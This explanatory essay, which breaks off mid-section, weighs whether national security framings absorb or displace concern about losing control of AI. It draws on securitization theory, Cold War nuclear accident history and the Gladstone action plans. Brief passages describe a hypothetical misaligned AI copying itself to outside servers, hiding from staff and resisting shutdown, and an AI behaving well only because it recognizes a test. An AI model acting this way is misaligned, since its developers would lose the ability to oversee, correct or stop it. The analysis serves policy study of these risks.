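# Whether national security framings absorb or displace concern about losing control of AI

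## What it means for security policy to absorb or displace concern about loss of control

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that does serious harm. For a long time, mainly computer scientists and philosophers worried about it. Since 2024, writers on national security have begun to count it among the threats to the state, alongside rival powers and terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposed security strategy for advanced AI, has a section on loss of control directly after its sections on competition between states and terrorism.

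People who take the danger of losing control of AI seriously disagree about whether the involvement of security ministries helps. Some think these ministries can give the problem the money, authority and seriousness it lacked. Others expect them to look for a foreign enemy and conclude that the country must win an AI race, which would make loss of control more likely. Judging between these views requires terms from both AI safety and international relations.

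### Loss of control, misuse and theft

Suppose an AI system writes software inside the company that built it. It copies itself to outside servers, hides the copies from the staff, and goes on running, and doing damage, when they try to shut it down. That is loss of control, and nobody ordered it. The likely cause is misalignment, which means that the system pursues goals other than those its developers or users meant it to have. (Misalignment does not always end this way. If the operators notice it and switch the system off, something has gone wrong but nothing has got away.)

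Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Someone who gets a chatbot's help in making a biological weapon, for example, stays in control of the chatbot throughout. Theft is separate from misuse. Spies who copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, possess the system. The consequences depend on what they want from it and how it behaves when they use it.

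Some policies divide the subject less finely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes the policy of the South Korean company NAVER, which sorts the harms people fear into loss of control and misuse. NAVER defines loss of control as severe disempowerment of the human species, and the reviewers criticize the policy for not breaking that category down further. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more careful, with separate sections on information security, malicious use and loss of control.

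Definitions of AI loss of control vary, and few say what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews current definitions and finds that most are about people failing to constrain an AI system. Some refer to lost oversight, others to systems that operate outside human control or actively undermine it. The paper proposes defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, humanity can lose control without any AI gaining it, and can lose it to systems far short of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). This is probably too broad for sorting security policies. But the paper also observes that control always belongs to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. A security official who says "we might lose control" may therefore mean that people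 could lose control to machines, or that one country could lose it to another.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization means persuading an audience that an issue threatens survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. The standard account of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes its parts. A securitizing actor presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a referent object, which is whatever needs protecting, traditionally the state. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. Extraordinary measures are actions that go beyond ordinary politics. For example, a president attempts securitization by telling legislators that terrorists threaten the nation's survival and asking them for surveillance powers they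 would normally refuse.

The theory does not require the threat to be real. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a bet or a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction from E-International Relations, gives the example of people who called the migrant camp at Calais "the Jungle", which portrayed it as lawless and dangerous.

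Scholars dispute how much the speaker can do alone. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on how politicians repeat ambiguous phrases, points out that the 1998 book describes two steps, an argument and then its acceptance by a significant audience, which seems closer to persuading than to promising. The two-step version is more useful for AI because a paragraph on loss of control in a strategy document is only the argument. If an audience accepted it, the evidence will appear later in laws, budgets and orders.

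Wæver also doubted that the word "security" could lose its core association with defence and the state. Addressing a problem in security terms evokes a threat and a defender and gives the state an important role, which Wæver wrote "is not always an improvement."

Loss of control fits that picture badly, because the system that goes wrong may belong to the state's own contractor, and it can go wrong without anyone abroad intending harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threat from the language of risk. Speakers who use the language of threat point to an antagonist, insist on urgency and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy, while those who use the language of risk describe conditions that could lead to harm and justify precautions such as safety margins. An accident with a state's own AI is much easier to describe as a risk, but security institutions have more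 practice with threats.

### Sears on dangers common to humanity

Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which the thing to protect is humanity rather than one nation. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, wrote a dissertation on why macrosecuritization keeps failing. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract. No world authority can speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers see the technology as a threat to everybody that they should restrain together, or see their rival as the threat. When they take the second view, which Sears called national securitization, they fear each other more than the common danger, and each relies on its own strength. Sears named three conditions that decide which view they take: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic interest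 groups have over the state, and what political leaders believe about threats.

The dissertation treats three cases at length: the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, covers more cases. Sears held that the great powers had agreed to take extraordinary action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause), but not on international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, AI or biodiversity loss.

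This is only a tendency in a small set of cases, and the scoring is debatable. Belfield, who admires Sears's work, doubted that the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. Belfield also thought that controlling anti-ballistic missiles was an excellent example of great-power cooperation, which would add a success. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) is harsher than Sears and finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far.

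The biological case is also awkward because, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states dismantled their programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. The United States wanted to reduce the risk that such weapons would spread to its adversaries. On their account, national self-interest made the common measure possible in one of Sears's three main cases.

Macrosecuritization can also fail without rivalry between states. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, examines the atomic bomb. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, stresses that people in the 1940s did not agree that the bomb was an existential threat. Leading scientists called for international control, President Truman half believed them, and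 Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, social arrangements built around the weapons had made them costly and difficult to eliminate. Each government can also easily leave a catastrophe to the next when it is improbable in any given year. The article suggests that both problems may recur with AI. If they do, a government could neglect loss of control even without rivalry, so the neglect alone would not show that a security framing had caused it.

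Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question Sears's basic assumption that the logic of security stays the same when the thing to protect grows from a nation to a species. They argue that this logic developed around national sovereignty and may still divide people into "us" and "them" when the aim is to protect humanity. Somebody also has to decide what counts as protecting humanity, and a few powerful states could pass off their own interests as everyone's.

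Sears's pattern is still a fair warning about what tends to happen when a common danger appears during a rivalry. It cannot settle the question for AI, because AI is one of the failures in the tally and its case is still unfinished.

### Absorb, displace or recast

Security policy absorbs concern about loss of control when it treats loss of control as a danger in its own right, with measures aimed at it and someone responsible for them. The hope that this can happen rests on the powers and resources that security establishments already have. They have legal powers to compel and forbid, and legislatures give them budgets that civilian safety bodies rarely get. Their staff can keep secrets, so a company could show them an alarming test result that it would never publish. They also know things about foreign laboratories that outside researchers do not. Unlike most other parts of government,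 they employ people to prepare for events that have never happened and probably will not happen this year, such as a nuclear war.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue from self-interest. An AI system beyond human control would harm individual states along with everyone else, and several governments might share the motive of keeping their monopoly on force. It is usually easier for one state to act than to start a multilateral negotiation, so national measures could be a first step toward international ones. Lewis-Jones (2025) makes a related point about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, arguing that a state that neglects the survival of humanity undermines its own survival, which is the core of national security.

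This doesn't show that the security route is the best one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves prefer to manage AI as a risk within conventional policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and governments impose comparable rules on drug and aircraft makers without declaring an emergency. Absorption therefore has to do better than ordinary regulation, not just better than nothing. That test is easier to pass where ordinary regulation has no political prospects.

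Security policy displaces concern about loss of control when other threats, usually a rival state, take its place in attention, budgets or decisions. Sears wrote in 2020 that a national-security frame could make existential threats worse. One reason is that people who deal with adversaries for a living tend to see threats as adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed twenty-five texts on AI by American government bodies, technical organisations and news media, and tagged passages by theme. They counted 696 references to China in the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the President and Congress. Militarization made up 10.67 per cent of the tags in that report and regulation 3.34 per cent, compared with 1.60 and 20.32 per cent in Biden's executive order. They also group Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*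 with the texts that present a rival nation as the threat.

Tags measure how people wrote, not what agencies later did, and an advisory commission on national security has a different job from a president issuing rules. Still, the comparison suggests that one government can use both framings within a few years, and that its choice depends a lot on which institution is writing.

Classification lets cleared officials read a bad test result, but it also keeps the result from outside researchers who might explain it and from voters who might object. A security framing adds pressure to move fast. Wæver drew on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, to argue that once an issue becomes a test of survival between states, the first rule for each side is to use everything it has, even if the contest isn't military. Under that rule, six months of extra testing seems to give the enemy an advantage.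 Advocates of a race reply that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Their argument depends on whether leaders who have told everyone that the lead is necessary for survival would ever agree to give up any of it for the sake of caution.

Displacement also requires existing concern about loss of control. If no part of a government was working on the problem before the security officials arrived, their indifference to it has changed very little.

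A third possibility is that officials recast the concern, keeping the words "loss of control" but treating the danger as something else, such as theft, a computer break-in or a rival's recklessness. For example, officials might order American companies to guard their model weights so that China cannot copy them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a measure like this could benefit humanity at large, because fewer malicious groups would get hold of dangerous models and progress would be less likely to accelerate uncontrollably. The same security might also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, but it would not affect how the model behaves when doing the work its owners give it. Recasting can thus produce useful policy and still leave nobody working on misalignment. Loose definitions of "loss of control" make recasting easy, since an official can switch from one meaning to another without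 noticing.

### Five questions for judging a case

Five questions help to tell the three outcomes apart.

1. Do officials name loss of control as a danger in its own right? A passing mention in a list of AI risks is weak evidence. A description of how it might come about, separate from the passages on terrorists and spies, is better.

2. Does the danger, as they describe it, come from their own country's AI or only from a rival's? A government that fears only foreign accidents has a reason to hurry and none to check its own laboratories, although a misaligned system could come out of either.

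3. Does any measure address misalignment, as distinct from theft or misuse? Export controls and guarded data centres mostly deal with other people. Tests of whether a model deceives its overseers, or conditions that a developer must meet before using it, deal with the model. Where officials use the words and have no such measure, they have probably recast the concern.

4. Does an office with money and authority own the problem? Strategy documents cost little. A named office with staff, a budget and the power to demand information or stop a project is much harder to fake, and harder for the next administration to forget.

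5. What gives way when safety costs speed? This one is the most telling and the hardest to answer, because the evidence exists only where the two have collided: a failed test before a promised release, say, or a safeguard that would delay a weapon. Until that happens, officials can sincerely promise both.

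## Nuclear weapons accidents inside Cold War military institutions

Safety and speed conflicted many times in the American nuclear weapons programme, and enough of its records are now public to show which took priority. Because an accidental nuclear explosion at home could happen without any enemy action, the armed forces had to treat their own weapons as a danger to the country during an arms race. A government that worries about its own AI is in roughly the same position.

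### Could the first bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air around it. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they are hot enough, and the energy this releases might heat more nitrogen until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos, recalled that Robert Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

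A nuclear fire can spread through the air only if it gains more energy than it loses, as *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains. Fusing two nitrogen nuclei yields up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which heats the surrounding air if the energy stays nearby. Meanwhile, hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass straight through air and carry energy away. In a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor. It stayed above one at every temperature they considered, although it shrank as the air got hotter.

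Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed a rate that they expected to be too high. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rate, which proved lower than they had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data.

Compton's supposed limit on the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had exceeded about three in one million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."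 He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had kept worrying because he never saw the calculations. The figure has also changed in retelling, and an addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million.

The 1946 report contains an energy ratio but no probability of catastrophe, so the limit is poor evidence that the Manhattan Project had a numerical standard for acceptable risk. The evidence is much stronger that the bomb's builders themselves raised the danger and worked on it in secret. By Compton's later account, he and Oppenheimer concluded in 1942 that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger. The first test went ahead in July 1945 without those experiments, relying on theory that turned out to be right.

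### Always and never

Once the United States had thousands of bombs, it faced a more ordinary problem. A nuclear state wants a weapon that always explodes when ordered and never explodes otherwise. The journalist Eric Schlosser described the problem this way in a talk on his history *Command and Control* (2013), according to the historian Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013). The two demands conflict because every switch that has to close before a bomb can explode is one more part that might stick in a war, and every step that gets a bomber into the air sooner tends to remove a safeguard.

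Early nuclear bombs favoured safety over readiness. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), an introduction by an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes bombs whose nuclear material came in a separate capsule, which the crew usually inserted in flight. If the aircraft crashed before then, the bomb's conventional explosive might go off, but there could be no nuclear explosion. However, capsules exposed workers to radiation, were hard to keep track of, and could not be inserted into a missile warhead in flight. Later designs sealed the nuclear material inside at the factory. This made the weapons easier to maintain and ready for immediate use, but it removed the simplest safeguard, which was keeping the nuclear material separate.

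The Air Force also kept B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not catch them all on the ground. This practice, called airborne alert, exposed sealed weapons to aircraft accidents.

### Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Each had about 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Wellerstein reconstructs the sequence from a declassified 1987 review. Each bomb had an arming pin that the crew could pull from the cockpit with a lanyard. The pin came out only sideways, so a simple fall should not have removed it. But as the aircraft broke up, its weapons bay twisted, which pulled the pin from one bomb and armed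 its generator. As that bomb fell clear, a cable came loose and the generator supplied power. Pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, the timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal.

Only the "ready-safe" switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, kept the bomb from detonating. Nobody had moved it from safe. In a film Sandia made for its own staff, engineers remark that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, and add that this kind of switch had operated by accident in thirty-odd other incidents.

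At Goldsboro, as Wellerstein points out, the bomb was going through its normal firing sequence, which would have detonated its explosive correctly. Sceptics have replied that an implosion bomb is very hard to set off by accident because its explosive has to detonate on all sides at the same moment, but that objection applies to a bomb damaged by impact, not to one being fired normally. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident eight years later in "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb" and concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

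Accounts differ even on basic facts. Wolfgang, citing the Pentagon's unclassified summaries, writes that the conventional explosive did not detonate in either bomb. According to the 1987 review, it detonated in the one that fell without a parachute. Part of that bomb, containing highly enriched uranium, is still in the ground, and the government bought the right to prevent digging there.

The flights continued until 1968, although senior officials knew how close the accidents had come to disaster. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a meeting that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted nuclear explosions in North Carolina and Texas. He was arguing against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, partly because an accident might start a war. He also doubted that the Soviet Union was spending as much as the United States on preventing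 accidents.

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, and seven of the eleven crew died. Conventional explosive in the bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material. Cleanup crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States, and the Navy recovered one bomb from the sea in April. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and the fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The cleanup took four months and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

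Grounding the bombers did not make missiles safer. On 18 September 1980 a technician working in a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the shaft and pierced the missile's fuel tank. Early the next morning the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring twenty-one other people. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate or leak. Schlosser centers *Command and Control* on this accident and shows that crews had detailed checklists for routine work but very little guidance once the fuel was leaking. The Air Force retired its last Titan II in 1987.

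### What one in a million means

The Pentagon set numerical limits in the spring of 1968. They are known as the Walske criteria, after Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an internal history of weapons safety, dates the work on them to 1967 and 1968, so it had begun before Thule. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints the wording. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed

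- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
- one in a million for each accident or exposure, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash.

A companion rule covers one-point safety. In an implosion bomb, a shell of conventional explosive squeezes the nuclear material evenly. A bullet or fragment would set off the shell at one point and squeeze the material unevenly. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The rule also requires this safety to come from the shape and materials of the nuclear parts, not from a separate device that might fail.

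The Pentagon acknowledges 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved a single weapon that just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³², or about one in 31,000. With four weapons in each accident, as at Palomares and Thule, the chance would have been about one in 7,800. These figures show the risk the standard would allow. They don't estimate the actual risk, because most of the weapons in those accidents were older than the criteria and some had no capsule inserted.

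The record of 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation is little help in estimating the actual risk. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan credits it to safety technology and procedures refined over time, but warns that the risk can never be fully eliminated. If the chance of a detonation had been one in a hundred per accident, ten thousand times the limit, the country would still have had about a 72 per cent chance of getting through all 32 without one. The probability of a clean record falls below one in twenty only when the chance reaches about 9 per cent per accident. The record therefore rules out very unsafe weapons, but it cannot show whether the weapons were highly safe or only moderately so.

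### Locks, strong links and weak links

Engineers also could not confirm a failure rate of one in a million by testing. By the usual statistical rule, a laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, but only about three thousand to support a rate of one in a thousand. Wolfgang describes how the designers therefore put two barriers in series, each with a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. If the barriers fail independently, both will fail in at most one accident in a million.

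Sandia developed this approach in 1972 under the name Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It works as follows.

1. A sealed barrier surrounds the parts that can fire the weapon and keeps out stray electricity from lightning, damaged wiring or the aircraft's own circuits.

2. Two switches called strong links guard the only openings in the barrier. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight to a target. The designers choose signals unlike anything an accident is likely to produce. They avoid the standard voltages of commercial power supplies, for instance.

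3. Inside the barrier, a part essential for detonation serves as the weak link. It might be a capacitor that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do. In a fire the weapon becomes a dud before its barriers give way.

The weak link is there because multiplying the strong links' failure probabilities works only if they fail independently. If one accident in ten thousand were hot enough to defeat both strong links, the combined risk would be at least one in ten thousand, a hundred times the limit, however well each switch did in separate tests. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft alone had set off most of the arming sequence. Jones counted failures in three of the four safety devices, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013).

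Permissive action links are coded locks in a nuclear weapon's arming circuit. The soldiers who hold the weapon cannot arm it until a higher command sends them the code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, when many of the weapons were on allied bases with few American guards. A lock may stop a thief or a disobedient officer, but it does not protect the weapon against fire. It also makes it less certain that the weapon can be used when ordered, since a crew that never receives the code cannot fire. In 1990 American missile submarines still needed no outside code to launch, although the order to launch had to come from outside. The House Armed Services Committee's panel praised the Navy's other controls but asked whether submarines should continue to operate without such a code.

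### Sixteen years for one missile

Most of the pressure for safer weapons came from engineers at the weapons laboratories. In 1968 a Sandia vice-president, Jack Howard, set up an independent group to assess safety, and Stan Spray led its study of how weapons behaved in accidents. Bob Peurifoy, another Sandia engineer, is the central figure in Schlosser's account of the later campaign to refit old weapons. In autumn 1974 Sandia formally questioned the safety of the weapons on bombers kept ready for immediate take-off.

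Outside panels took up the case in 1985, 1988 and 1990. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired the last of them, for the House Armed Services Committee. Its report supplies most of these dates:

| Problem or remedy | Known or available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe bombs on airborne alert | Goldsboro, 1961 | Flights ended in 1968 |
| Strong links and weak links | Developed in 1972 | In the first weapons in 1977 and in 52 per cent of the stockpile by 1990 |
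| Refitting older weapons | Methods identified in 1973 | Work began in 1984 |
| SRAM-A missiles on alert bombers | Warnings from 1974 | Off the bombers in June 1990 |

The SRAM-A was a short-range missile that bombers carried while waiting on the runway with crews on call. Engineers feared that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into the line of parked bombers, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. Their warnings circulated internally for sixteen years, but Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, took the missiles off the bombers only after the danger became public.

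The armed services had reasons to resist safer designs. Insensitive high explosive, which survives most crashes and fires without detonating, has about two-thirds the energy of ordinary high explosive, so a warhead that uses it is bigger and heavier. When the Navy chose a warhead for its Trident II missile in 1983, the safer explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, modestly reducing the yield, or losing perhaps a tenth of the range. The Navy kept the ordinary explosive, arguing that the safety gain was almost insignificant because its missiles stayed far from towns. That argument was reasonable, but the warheads sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate if a crew dropped the missile while loading it. A safer propellant in that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent.

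Money went to new weapons before old ones. Planners expected to replace the old weapons, so they did not upgrade them, but the old weapons stayed in service. The official policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which let whoever set the requirements decide how much safety was enough. The service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most members reported to that service, so an officer who objected might damage his career. At the civilian Department of Energy, the top nuclear weapons post had been vacant or filled temporarily for more than three years.

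The laboratories were under pressure too. Stevens recalls that Sandia treated delivery dates as absolute requirements and, to his knowledge, had never missed one. When critics challenged that record, Peurifoy helped compile proof that other agencies had caused every delay.

Both departments did act on safety. The Drell panel commended them because no accident since 1968 had spread plutonium, and it noted that they had quickly modified some unsafe artillery shells once they understood the problem. The security establishment had absorbed concern about accidents by setting numerical limits on them and employing engineers to meet those limits. But it usually put off safety improvements when meeting the limits meant giving up range, yield or new production.

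### Sagan and the high-reliability school

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared two competing theories of dangerous technology to explain nuclear weapons accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, developed one theory by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that some organizations run hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. In these organizations, leaders put safety first, backup systems and people cover for failures, crews train constantly, and everyone learns from mistakes. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) presented the other theory. It argued that when many parts interact in unexpected ways and one failure quickly causes the next, serious accidents will eventually happen, however hard people try to prevent them.

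Sagan chose to study American nuclear weapons because their safety record seemed to offer the optimists their strongest case, but he found a long series of near misses in the archives. Backups can make people careless, and some of the near misses were caused by the safeguards themselves. The bomber that crashed at Thule had been circling to monitor the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. If one of its bombs had exploded near the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and would have lost the bomber too, which would have looked very much like the start of a war.

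Sagan also argues that organizations have goals besides safety, and that the people who report an accident are often the people it would embarrass. In his account, they blame an operator, keep the file secret and carry on, so other units never learn from the accident.

La Porte replied in a 1994 comment, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that the Berkeley group had described how certain organizations work and had never promised that any of them could eliminate accidents. Either side can cite a near miss as evidence, because it shows both that something went wrong and that something else caught it. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear detonation are also too few to settle the dispute, as the arithmetic above shows.

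Sagan has the much stronger argument about interests and secrecy. The 1990 panel described the same conflicts of interest from the inside before his book appeared. The Jones memorandum became public 52 years after Goldsboro, and the missiles that had worried engineers since 1974 were taken off the bombers only after a public disclosure. The optimists can fairly reply that the remedies also came from inside. Sandia's engineers had clearances, test data and their own channel to Washington, and modern weapons are much safer because of them. These engineers learned what was wrong despite the secrecy, but it delayed when anyone with power had to act on what they found.

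### How far the case carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them borrow deterrence theory, which is a separate use of the analogy. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is general-purpose, hard-to-detect software built by private companies, and that people disagree about its dangers far more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson.

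For loss of control, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that bombs have no goals. A capacitor fails at the same temperature in a test as in a real crash, so Sandia could heat, crush and drop the parts and expect the results to hold. A misaligned AI system might behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. Strong links depend on signals that lightning and fire are very unlikely to produce by chance, but a capable AI system might work out the signal and send it. Coded locks are a closer parallel because they are designed to stop an intelligent opponent, but that opponent is outside the weapon.

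Testing and calculation had limits even for bombs. In the late 1980s, faster computers let designers simulate detonations in three dimensions, and they found that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than they had believed. The Drell panel concluded that nobody could confirm that the risk was as low as one in a million for every possible accident. It recommended that teams of outsiders look for flaws in each design, with direct access to the two cabinet secretaries, and wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who called a weapon safe.

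That advice would also apply to AI, because it concerns how people behave when a safety problem is inconvenient. The weapons laboratories answered to a different department from the services that used the bombs, and their engineers could object without a general's permission. By contrast, an AI company that builds, tests and sells a model does all three under one management.

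## The Gladstone reports of 2024 and 2025

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the State Department bureau that deals with nuclear, chemical and biological dangers invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a company of four people, won the contract and delivered an action plan in February 2024. Fourteen months later, the company published a plan for protecting an American superintelligence project from Chinese spies. Two of the three authors were the same, and both times they warned that people might lose control of advanced AI, but the context of the warning was very different the second time.

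### A commission from the nonproliferation bureau

Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing American officials on AI since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation was the first office the brothers found whose job was to deal with such risks. Its contract for the study was worth only $250,000.

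The bureau, a security institution, asked about misalignment before most of the public had heard of chatbots. Gladstone described the commission as an assessment of the risk from "weaponized and misaligned AI", in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on thirteen months of conversations with more than two hundred people in three governments, the leading AI companies, cloud providers and safety organizations. Beall had worked on AI at the Defense Department. The first page carries a notice that the views are the authors' and do not reflect those of the State Department.

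Gladstone named two catastrophic risks, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is misuse, in which people use AI for biological, chemical or computer attacks. Gladstone defined loss of control in a footnote as a failure of alignment, in which a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The company had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This narrow definition leaves out a less capable system that does serious damage before anyone can stop it, and people who gradually hand over decisions because doing so is convenient. But it is clearly distinct from theft or a rival's recklessness, so it is hard to recast as either.

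Harris and colleagues blamed both risks largely on competition between American companies. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the race to human-level AI uses up margin that the companies might otherwise devote to safety. Foreign governments appear in the plan mainly as possible thieves and as rivals that might later start races of their own.

### Five lines of effort and an 18-month margin

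The plan has five parts, which the authors called lines of effort.

1. For the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow AI development, an interagency task force, interim safety rules for developers, and controls on the supply of advanced chips.

2. Agencies would train staff, write contingency plans and build an indications-and-warnings framework. Intelligence services use such frameworks to agree in advance which observations would mean that trouble is coming.

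3. The government would pay for safety research, including research on alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and would develop standards.

4. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license AI development, along with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers.

5. Diplomats would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify it, and a joint regime with allies to control the chip supply.

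Only the research money is specifically for misalignment. Most of the other measures would work against either risk, since an agency could refuse a licence over a terrorist customer or over a model that deceives its testers. Still, the plan describes a danger that could come from American AI and proposes an office to be responsible for it.

Harris and colleagues borrowed an idea from nuclear policy to decide how strict the limits should be. A country's nuclear breakout time is how long it would need to make the material for one bomb. They defined AI breakout time as how long someone would need to train, from scratch, a system that equals the current best. Their example was a regime under which matching GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would take 18 months even on worst-case assumptions. The delay is meant to give governments time to notice and respond.

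Some rough arithmetic shows what this would involve. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of the time, Nvidia's H100, managed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds. The number of chips that would take 18 months is therefore

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 4.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 1,100.

Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. A regulator who wanted everyone without a licence to stay 18 months behind would have to track quite small clusters. Better algorithms also shrink the margin. If they halve the computation needed, the same 1,100 chips finish the job in nine months. To address this, the 2024 report suggested that the new agency might explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, according to TIME, but conceded that this could hurt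 American industry and might prove unworkable.

### Critics, and what became of the plan

The full 247-page document, which TIME obtained, went further than its summary. It proposed that Congress make it a crime to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Below that limit, frontier companies would need the government's permission to train and release new models. Authorities would also "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for offenders.

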